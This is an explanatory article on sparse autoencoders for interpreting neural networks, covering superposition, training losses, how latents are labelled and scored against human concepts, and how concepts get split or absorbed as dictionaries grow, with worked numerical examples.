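# How well sparse autoencoder features match human concepts, and how large the dictionary must be

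## What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity using a few active units from a very long list. Researchers hope that each unit will match one property of the input that a person can recognise, such as French text or a date. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal workings. Researchers first applied it to language models in 2023, and by 2026 they were training autoencoders with a million units on a single layer.

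### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but the vector is usually hard to interpret neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

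The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (properties that the network itself represents) than its activation vector has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give every feature its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, a reading taken along an overlapping direction picks up a little of it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent on most inputs, they are seldom active together and interfere little.

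Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks that were given five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

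A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions also makes every neuron respond to several features. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the working assumption that superposition occurs. If there are more features than dimensions, a useful decomposition also needs more directions than dimensions.

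### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write x for an activation vector of d numbers, and n for the number of units in the autoencoder, which are its latents. The standard version has two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row per latent, and each latent's score measures how well the activation vector matches its row, adjusted by a bias from b. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The result, z, holds n activation values, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is one column of D. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its activation value, plus a constant offset c. The number n is the dictionary size, or width, and n divided by d is the expansion factor.

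Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small over a large sample of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of all activation values. Researchers use this sum as a substitute for the number of active latents, because that number changes only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for gradient descent.

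Shi and colleagues discuss three features stored in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another. An autoencoder for this case could have three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), encoder rows equal to those directions, and biases and an offset of zero. We can work through the steps with the activation vector (−1, 1.732) as input.

| Latent | Score | After ReLU | Contribution to the reconstruction |
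|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 2 | 2 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (−1, 1.732) |
| 3 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | 0 | none |

One latent fires and the reconstruction is exact, but the loss is 0.2 because of the penalty, with λ = 0.1. If training lowered the activation from 2 to 1.95, the error would rise to 0.0025 and the penalty would fall to 0.195, reducing the loss to 0.1975. The penalty therefore pushes every activation below the value that gives the best reconstruction.

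The same autoencoder does worse when features occur together. Suppose feature 1 is present at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1, which gives the vector (1.5, 0.866). The scores are now 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only latent 1 fires, and feature 2 is missing from the reconstruction. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method could distinguish that from the vector for no features at all. The autoencoder therefore recovers features better when they rarely occur together.

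Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder computes all n scores, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − c))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

With k = 1, the example above gives the same result, except that nothing now pulls the value 2 downwards. Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Two common related methods are BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs so that a complicated input can use more than a simple one, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

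### The numbers that describe a trained autoencoder

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, which is k in a TopK autoencoder. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from using the average activation vector every time, so a value of 0.8 means the reconstruction reproduces 80 per cent of the variation.

Both describe the vectors, not how the network uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 case study by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents near one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output, and an autoencoder trained partly on the output used only two latents there. Researchers therefore often also feed the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much its predictions worsen. The result depends heavily on the baseline.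 Gao and colleagues report that their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 preserves 98.2 per cent of the model's performance when the baseline is removing the layer's activity altogether. By their preferred measure, the patched model predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest autoencoder by starting the encoder with the decoder's weights, transposed, and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reduce the remaining error. Later recipes sometimes report no dead latents, but using a different standard. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained autoencoders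 with 2²⁰ latents (about a million) on three layers of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and every latent fired at least once in 1.5 billion tokens. That sample is 150 times as long as Gao and colleagues', so a latent has far more chances to count as alive.

### The first dictionaries for language models

Two groups applied the method to language models within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 numbers. Their latents scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability than neurons, random directions or the output of older statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the final one.

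Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, chose a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which was about the simplest language model that nobody could yet explain. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

One of those 4,096 latents fires mostly on text in Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98 per cent of those on which it fires strongly. "Text in Arabic script" is a concept, a property that people can name and check. The latent is a learned unit, and it does not match the concept exactly. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic definite article), and a different latent fired on exactly those five. Where the tokenizer had split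 an Arabic character in two, the original latent typically fired only on the second piece, and a third latent fired on the first.

The feature is whatever the network itself represents, and here that is much harder to identify. The network may have one feature for Arabic script, which the autoencoder has split up, or it may have several, for articles and for pieces of characters, which the autoencoder has found correctly. The latent does reflect something real in the network. When Bricken and colleagues forced it to a high value, the model began to write Arabic script, and a second network trained from a different random start yielded a latent whose activity correlated with it at 0.91. Neither result shows where one feature ends and the next begins, and Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features.

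A feature does not have to be a human concept. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining features as properties that humans understand, because a network might well use a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. Much of the literature, including the two 2023 papers, calls the learned units "features", but Shi and colleagues call them "latents" because work on recovery has to establish whether these units are the model's features.

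### How latents get their labels

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers collect passages on which it fires, mark the tokens responsible, and look for what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues did this both by hand and with the language model Claude. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure others had developed for neurons, in which a language model reads sample passages and writes a description of the latent. The model then uses only the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

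The first five latents of one of their dictionaries, in arbitrary order, give a fair idea of the results. GPT-4 described them as parts of individual names (score 0.33), actions performed by a subject or object (−0.11), the letter W and words beginning with it (0.55), the number 5 along with some names and nouns (0.57), and legal terms and case references (0.19). All five descriptions sound reasonable, but the second does not predict when its latent activates.

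People cannot write and score descriptions for millions of latents, so the open-source pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to do both. Later protocols differ mostly in which passages they give the labelling model. Giving it only passages where a latent fires can produce descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored highly. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore gives the labelling model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of activation strength. A second model then tests the description,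 partly on passages where the latent does not fire but another with a similar decoder direction does. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) let an agent propose rival explanations and write new prompts to test them, which produced better labels than writing them in one pass.

Labels can be very specific. In the work of Zhuo and colleagues, GPT-5.5 labeled one latent "Binary search loop condition" because it fires only on the "<=" sign in binary search algorithms. But every label is a guess made about a latent after training, and it does not change the latent.

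### What people choose and what training optimises

Researchers choose the dictionary size and the sparsity setting (λ or k) before training, and training then fits that number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. A dictionary's size is therefore not an estimate of how many features the network has, which remains unknown.

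A low loss does not show that an autoencoder is useful. Gao and colleagues note that comparing reconstruction errors across dictionary sizes is not a fair test, because more latents make a low error easier to reach. In the extreme case they describe, an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could keep a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working. They tried one based on total information, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they relied on a mixture of measurements and inspecting the latents by hand.

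The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents and has no term for agreement with human concepts. When a latent matches a concept, it is because the concept is a compact way to describe the activation vectors. When another description is more compact, training may lower the loss by splitting a concept among several latents or by stopping a general latent from activating when a more specific one does.

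Anyone who wants to draw conclusions from a sparse autoencoder therefore needs to know whether its latents match the concepts people want to find, and how many latents are enough to capture everything the model represents.

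## How a match between a latent and a human concept is measured

To test whether a latent matches a concept, researchers use a set of examples labeled for whether the concept is present. They compare the examples on which the latent fires with those labeled as containing the concept.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Suppose a concept occurs on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a latent fires on 500 tokens, 400 of which contain the concept. The latent's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

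| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Latent silent | 600 | 98,900 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

precision = 400 / 500 = 0.8

recall = 400 / 1,000 = 0.4

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.64 / 1.2 = 0.53

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average does, so excellent precision cannot make up for poor recall. Accuracy would be a bad choice here because a latent that never fired would be right on 99 per cent of tokens, almost as many as the 99.3 per cent this latent gets right.

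F1 depends on how common the concept is. A latent that fired on every token would have an F1 of 0.02 in this example, but 0.67 if the concept were present on half of all tokens. An F1 score therefore means little unless we know what a useless latent would score on the same data.

The same latent can look perfect to someone who reads only its strongest activations. Suppose the 200 strongest firings are all correct and the 100 mistakes are among the weakest. A reader who checks the top 20 passages finds the concept in every one. The reader also doesn't see the 600 missed tokens, because the sample contains only passages where the latent fired. Counting only the strongest 200 firings raises precision to 1 but lowers recall to 0.2 and F1 to 0.33. Misses can also be systematic, as when a more specific latent fires on some of the cases instead.

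### Labels taken from the strongest activations

This difficulty was central to the criticism of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper tested this latent's specificity, a form of precision that measures how often the text is relevant to the label when the latent fires. At very high activations, the text was about the bridge. Forcing the latent far above its normal maximum also made the model preoccupied with the bridge, which is causal evidence for the label.

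Robert Huben, who had worked on the 2023 study of the Pythia models, accepted both results but objected in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (Huben, 2024) that they covered a small part of the latent's activity. He compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". From Anthropic's graph, he estimated that the very high activations were less than 10 per cent of all the latent's firings. Anthropic's automatic rating classed the text at the median firing as irrelevant to the bridge.

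A latent whose label holds only at extreme values can still be used to steer a model, because the user can force it to such a value. It is harder to use as an alarm. Huben gives the example of a latent labelled "code error" that also fires on a lot of code without errors. An alarm triggered by any firing would go off constantly, and one with a high threshold would miss real errors.

A commenter on his post suggested weighting each firing by its strength, because removing weak activations damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. If the 400 correct firings in the example above had an average strength of 5 and the 100 mistakes an average strength of 1, the weighted precision would be 2,000 / 2,100, or 0.95, instead of 0.8. This seems a fair correction, although it does not change recall, and the commenter conceded that weak activations do affect the model.

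Labelling from the strongest examples is still common. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the ten sentences that most strongly activated each latent and asked for a label. One of their 12,288 latents activates on sentences about Ajax the football club, HMS Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero. If the ten strongest sentences had all been about football, GPT-4o-mini would probably have labelled the latent as the football club and missed the ship and the hero.

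### Concepts named in advance

Huben's other objection concerned the probability that the dictionary contains a latent for a concept, given that the concept is important. Specificity instead measures the probability that the text is relevant, given that the latent fires. Researchers cannot estimate the first probability by naming latents after training, because they see only the concepts that turned up. His test would be to name a concept first and then look for it in the dictionary.

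As a rough check, Huben took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed from its 1-million-latent dictionary and looked for counterparts in its list from the 34-million-latent dictionary. He found 7. For example, "discussion of biological weapons" had a counterpart, but "political revolution" and "descriptions of phishing" did not. This is weak evidence. A commenter pointed out that the lists were probably incomplete and estimated an 80 per cent chance of finding at least some of the missing latents in the larger dictionary, which Huben agreed was plausible.

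Board games allow a cleaner test because their rules supply a known list of concepts. In March 2024, Huben reported on his blog, *From AI to ZI*, that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 properties of the board in OthelloGPT, a model trained on games of Othello. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models trained on chess and Othello because nobody has a list of the features that a good autoencoder should find in an ordinary language model.

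### The best single latent and the best small group

The simplest measure of a match is the highest F1 that any single latent achieves on a labelled concept. This is too strict if the autoencoder has split the concept among several latents, each covering some of the cases. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore also look for a small group of latents, which counts as active if any member fires. They start with the latent that best fits the concept, set aside the examples it covers, and add the latent that best fits the rest. They repeat this until another latent no longer raises F1 or the group reaches a maximum size.

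In the example above, suppose a second latent fires on 300 tokens where the first is silent, and 250 of these are correct. The pair then fires on 800 tokens and is right on 650, which gives a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.72, up from 0.53. The gain depends on the latents covering different cases of the concept. Klotz and colleagues describe, for example, a "striped belly" split into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. A group that is active when either latent fires can't capture this concept, because recognising it would require both to fire together.

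They tested this on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs that people had annotated for colour, shape and pattern, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with between 128 and 4,096 latents. Because a larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match, they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder from every result.

For CLIP, groups of up to three latents always matched the annotations better than the best single latent. On the bird photographs, the effect of dictionary size depended on the method. BatchTopK autoencoders did best at 512 latents, and Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, at 256. TopK autoencoders improved up to 2,048, and JumpReLU autoencoders were still improving at 4,096. All four methods scored well below a probe, a simple classifier trained on the labels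 to read the same concepts directly from the model's activation vectors. The vectors therefore contained much information that neither single latents nor groups of up to three recovered. On the everyday scenes, which have fewer and more distinct labels, scores were higher and larger dictionaries did not clearly lower them.

How large should such a group be? Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, proposes a rule for choosing the number separately for each concept. The setting is an image generator, SDXL-Turbo, and 20 kinds of object such as birds and horses. A segmentation model marks which patches of each generated image contain the object. Baker ranks the latents by how much larger a share of the total activation they take up on the object than on other objects. A probe then learns to tell patches inside the object from patches outside it, using only the top k latents. The chosen k is the smallest that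 satisfies

accuracy(top k latents) ≥ 0.95 × accuracy(all latents)

with an upper limit of 64. If a probe on all latents is 90 per cent accurate, for example, the target is 85.5 per cent.

The rule requires no new images during the search, so it needs about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron, an earlier method that generates images to test many settings. The selected latents were also useful for editing. Suppressing them with an automatically chosen strength removed the object from 67.6 per cent of the images that should have lost it, and a classifier still recognised the other objects 99 per cent of the time. SAeUron removed the object from 72.2 per cent. When both methods searched over strengths, the figures were 82.7 and 93.7 per cent.

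The number that the rule produces still depends on the procedure, so a different ranking, or a target of 99 per cent instead of 95, would give a different number for the same concept. An accuracy target is also easy to meet for small objects. If an object fills 5 per cent of the patches, a probe that always predicts "no" is 95 per cent accurate, so a single uninformative latent could pass.

### Changing one attribute of the input

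A latent can have a high F1 because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a latent that matches "umbrella" may be responding to rain. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, and checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. In the bird pictures, they replaced one attribute with another, such as a solid breast pattern with a spotted one, and kept the bird's pose and background the same. In the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object.

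Their measure, TAPAScore, compares the matched latents before and after the edit. For both the added and the removed attribute, a pair counts as +1 if the attribute's matched group of latents switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average for the added attribute minus the average for the removed one. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, the latents for the added attribute switch on 30 times and off 5 times, an average of 0.25. If the latents for the removed attribute switch on 10 times and off 40 times, their average is −0.30. The score is then 0.25 − (−0.30) = 0.55. An autoencoder that always responded correctly would score 2, or 1 on the everyday scenes, where nothing is added.

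Trained autoencoders had TAPAScores well above those of untrained ones, which were close to zero. But larger dictionaries often scored worse, even where they matched the annotations better. For TopK autoencoders on the bird pictures, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, TAPAScore for BatchTopK and TopK rose until about 512 to 1,024 latents and then declined. For JumpReLU, it declined only at 4,096. Matryoshka autoencoders kept improving up to 2,048, though their scores were lower overall.

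Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes offer the best compromise. I would not infer a specific size for language models from this, since the largest dictionary they tested had 4,096 latents and those for language models can have millions. The main results also limit each group to three latents, which may disadvantage a large dictionary that divides concepts more finely, though they report that the search usually stops early even with a higher limit. The finding that the two kinds of measure can disagree carries over more easily. Across all their configurations, the match with annotations correlated positively with TAPAScore on the birds, but on the everyday scenes the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single latents.

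### How well activations separate labelled classes

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite about dictionary size. It compared the language models Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 with autoencoders trained on them, using five datasets in which every word or text belongs to one class, such as noun or verb for words and sport or business news for texts.

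The first step was to take the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class and measure how much these lists overlapped across all classes. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was about 38 per cent for the model's own neurons and 18 per cent for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents. A dictionary of about 65,000 latents had less overlap than the smaller one on every dataset.

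A unit on two lists may still fire at clearly different strengths for the two classes, so Fereidouni and colleagues also compared the full distributions of activation values. For k classes, write f₁ to fₖ for a unit's distribution on each class, M for their average, and H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The unit's separability is

D = √[(H(M) − average of H(f₁), …, H(fₖ)) / log₂ k]

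If the unit has the same distribution on every class, M equals each f and D is 0, and if the distributions never overlap, D is 1. The score for a layer or a dictionary is the average over its units.

| Dataset (number of classes) | Gemma-2-2B neurons | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
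| DBpedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The improvement over neurons is large, and Fereidouni and colleagues draw the same conclusion for both language models. It also had some practical value when they suppressed one class at a time and compared the loss of accuracy on that class with the loss on the others. Their method, which damps an activation in proportion to how likely it is to come from the target class, was more selective on latents than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, but switching units off completely was more selective on latents in only 19.

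The smaller gain from 16,000 to 65,000 latents is harder to interpret. A latent that fires for only one class automatically scores 1. Rarely active latents often fire for only one class by chance, and larger dictionaries tend to have more of them. Separability is also a weaker requirement than a match. A latent that fires at four distinct strengths for four news topics would score close to 1 without corresponding to any single topic, and a latent that fires on a tiny fraction of sports stories could score 1 with almost no recall. These results don't contradict Klotz and colleagues, because a larger dictionary may distinguish labelled classes better while its best-matching latents respond less reliably when one attribute changes.

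### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

A low score is easier to interpret if we know what a good dictionary could have achieved on the same task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built such a dictionary with labels in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used GPT-2 Small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that is repeated, and which of them comes first.

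For each value of each attribute, they computed one vector, the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. The vector for "the single name is Mary", for instance, is

u(Mary) = average activation when the single name is Mary − overall average activation

The supervised dictionary reconstructs any activation as the overall average plus three of these vectors, one per attribute. Each vector matches its concept with an F1 of 1 by construction, so the more informative tests measure the dictionary's effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers can replace the real activation with the reconstruction and check whether the model still gives the right name a higher probability. They can also subtract u(Mary) from the activation, add u(Anna), and check whether the model makes the same prediction as it would with the activation from a sentence that contained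 Anna.

Makelov and colleagues then gave sparse autoencoders the same tests. To change a name, they could remove one latent and add another. They chose the latents either by F1 score against the old and new names or by searching for the swap that brought the activation closest to the desired one, regardless of what the latents seemed to mean. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an autoencoder with one latent for every combination of the three attributes, about 100,000 in all, could otherwise score well even though each edit would overwrite the whole activation.

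Standard autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were markedly worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. TopK autoencoders came close to it, as did gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Both had been trained on sentences from the task itself, which made the task easier. Standard autoencoders did worse when trained on general web text than when trained on the task's sentences.

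The newer autoencoders came closest to the supervised dictionary when the search ignored the labels. This suggests that an autoencoder can hold the relevant information in a usable form even if its latents do not match the concepts people would name. The comparison is not quite even because the search could use the desired activation to choose latents.

### When the label may be the wrong unit

All these measures treat the human label as the standard. If a latent scores badly, the autoencoder may have failed, but the label may also describe something that the network doesn't represent as one thing. Makelov and colleagues raise this concern about earlier tests, which used concepts that were meaningful to people but might not correspond to the model's computations. They admit that they too chose attributes and imposed them on the model.

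The latent with an F1 of 0.53 could score much higher on the same text with a narrower label. Suppose the concept was "legal text", and 420 of the 1,000 labelled tokens were in case citations. If the latent's 400 correct firings were all on citations, then against the label "case citation" its precision is still 0.8, but its recall is 0.95 and its F1 is 0.87. As with the latent for Arabic script, we cannot tell from the scores whether the network represents the narrower category or the broader one. Similarly, Shin and Kim's Ajax latent is a poor match for the football club but may be a good one for the word "Ajax". Klotz and colleagues note that poor annotations lead researchers to match the wrong latents in the first place, so testing a latent by editing the input doesn't avoid the problem.

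If researchers may choose any label after seeing where a latent fires, they can match every latent perfectly by labelling it "the tokens on which this latent fires". Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed only labels that they could define from the task, and certain combinations of those labels.

Other evidence can sometimes narrow down the fault. If a probe cannot find the concept in the activation vectors, the autoencoder had nothing to recover. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may still not treat it as one unit. Successful editing is stronger evidence that it does. In GPT-2 Small, editing with the supervised vectors for the three attributes changed the model's predictions as intended. The labels were therefore at least workable units for that task, and an autoencoder that could not edit them was at fault. These tests take considerable work for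 each task, and researchers have so far done them mostly on sentences built from templates.

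## How a concept is split, absorbed or mixed with others

Training can make latents deviate from a concept even if the network stores that concept as a single clean direction, so some mismatches are not caused by a badly chosen label.

### One latent becomes several

Base64 is a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in their dictionary of 512 latents and three in their dictionary of 4,096. Of the three, one fired mostly on the digits in such strings, one mostly on the letters, and one on strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text. Researchers call it feature splitting when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a smaller one.

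A small calculation shows why training does this. Suppose the activation vector of every base64 token is the sum of a shared component b of length 1 and a component of length 0.5 specific to one of the three kinds of token. All these components are perpendicular to one another. A single latent along b leaves a squared error of 0.25 on each token. Three latents, each pointing along b plus the component for one kind, leave no error, and only one fires on each token. One latent for b and one for each kind would also leave no error and would keep the general concept, but two latents would fire on each token. A loss that rewards sparsity therefore favours the three narrow latents.

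In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case of splitting in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case l and another on tokens that begin with a capital L. They counted such splits by training a probe on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they treated it as part of the letter's group. Adding the second latent raised F1 sharply for L but hardly changed it for N. They also found that sparser autoencoders split letters more often.

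Splits like this do limited harm, because the narrower latents are easy to recognise and searching for a small group of latents can recover the concept. They cause more trouble when nobody knows which pieces to look for. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If the network's later layers respond to punctuation in general, an analyst would have to find all the pieces to see that response.

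### A general latent stops firing on some cases

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains and looks correct on most examples. In a simple example, the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child feature is the word "short", which never occurs without the parent. The parent occurs alone on 8 per cent of tokens and with the child on 2 per cent. Both features have strength 1, and their directions, p and c, are perpendicular.

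A faithful dictionary has one latent along the parent feature's direction, p, and one along the child feature's direction, c. A merged dictionary has one latent along p that fires only when the child is absent, and one along p + c that fires when both features are present.

| Features present | Probability | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, merged | Sum of activations, faithful | Sum of activations, merged |
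|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.414 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.108 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, so their explained variance is the same. The merged dictionary uses an average of 0.10 latents per token, compared with 0.12 for the other. Its parent latent still has perfect precision, but it fires on only 8 of every 10 tokens that contain the parent concept, a recall of 80 per cent.

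The L1 penalty, which adds up the activation values, also favours merging, but the saving is smaller because autoencoders usually keep every decoder direction at length 1. (Otherwise they could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and lowering the activations.) The vector p + c has length √2, so the merged latent has to fire at about 1.414. The average penalty is then 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 1.414, or about 0.108, against 0.12 for the faithful dictionary. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but merging frees one of its k places for another latent, which lowers the reconstruction error elsewhere (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *C²R*).

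Training can reach the merged dictionary gradually. Chanin and colleagues describe the path with a number δ that runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (merged). The parent latent's encoder row becomes p − δc, so its score on a token with both features falls to 1 − δ. The child latent's decoder direction becomes c + δp, which supplies the missing part:

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction stays exact throughout. If we rescale the decoder directions to length 1, the average L1 penalty is

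0.08 + 0.02 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

This falls from 0.12 at δ = 0 to 0.112 at δ = 0.5 and 0.108 at δ = 1, so gradient descent has a downhill path all the way.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the autoencoder merged that pair and still recovered the other two.

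Absorption can also weaken a latent without stopping it from firing entirely. In one version of the experiment, the parent feature's strength varied. The parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the parent and child features were both at full strength, and stopped firing when the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75. In another version, where the child feature occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

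Recall falls further as more children get latents of their own. If three children each occurred on 2 per cent of tokens, and the parent occurred alone on 4 per cent, the merged parent latent would have a recall of 40 per cent. A wider dictionary has room for more child latents, so absorption should increase with width.

### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a trained language model, Chanin and colleagues used a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples (tartan begins with T, mirth with M) and then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on the activation vectors at the new word. For each probe, they then picked the latent whose encoder row was closest to it in direction.

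The experiment used autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the model. The letter latents never matched the probes' F1 scores. They had high precision and low recall in very sparse autoencoders, and low precision and high recall in less sparse ones, so their performance depends on L0 as well as width.

Latent 6510 in an autoencoder at layer 3 looks like a detector for words beginning with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

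Removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues deleted the part of its decoder direction along the probe's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. Latent 1085 was therefore supplying the information about the letter S for this word.

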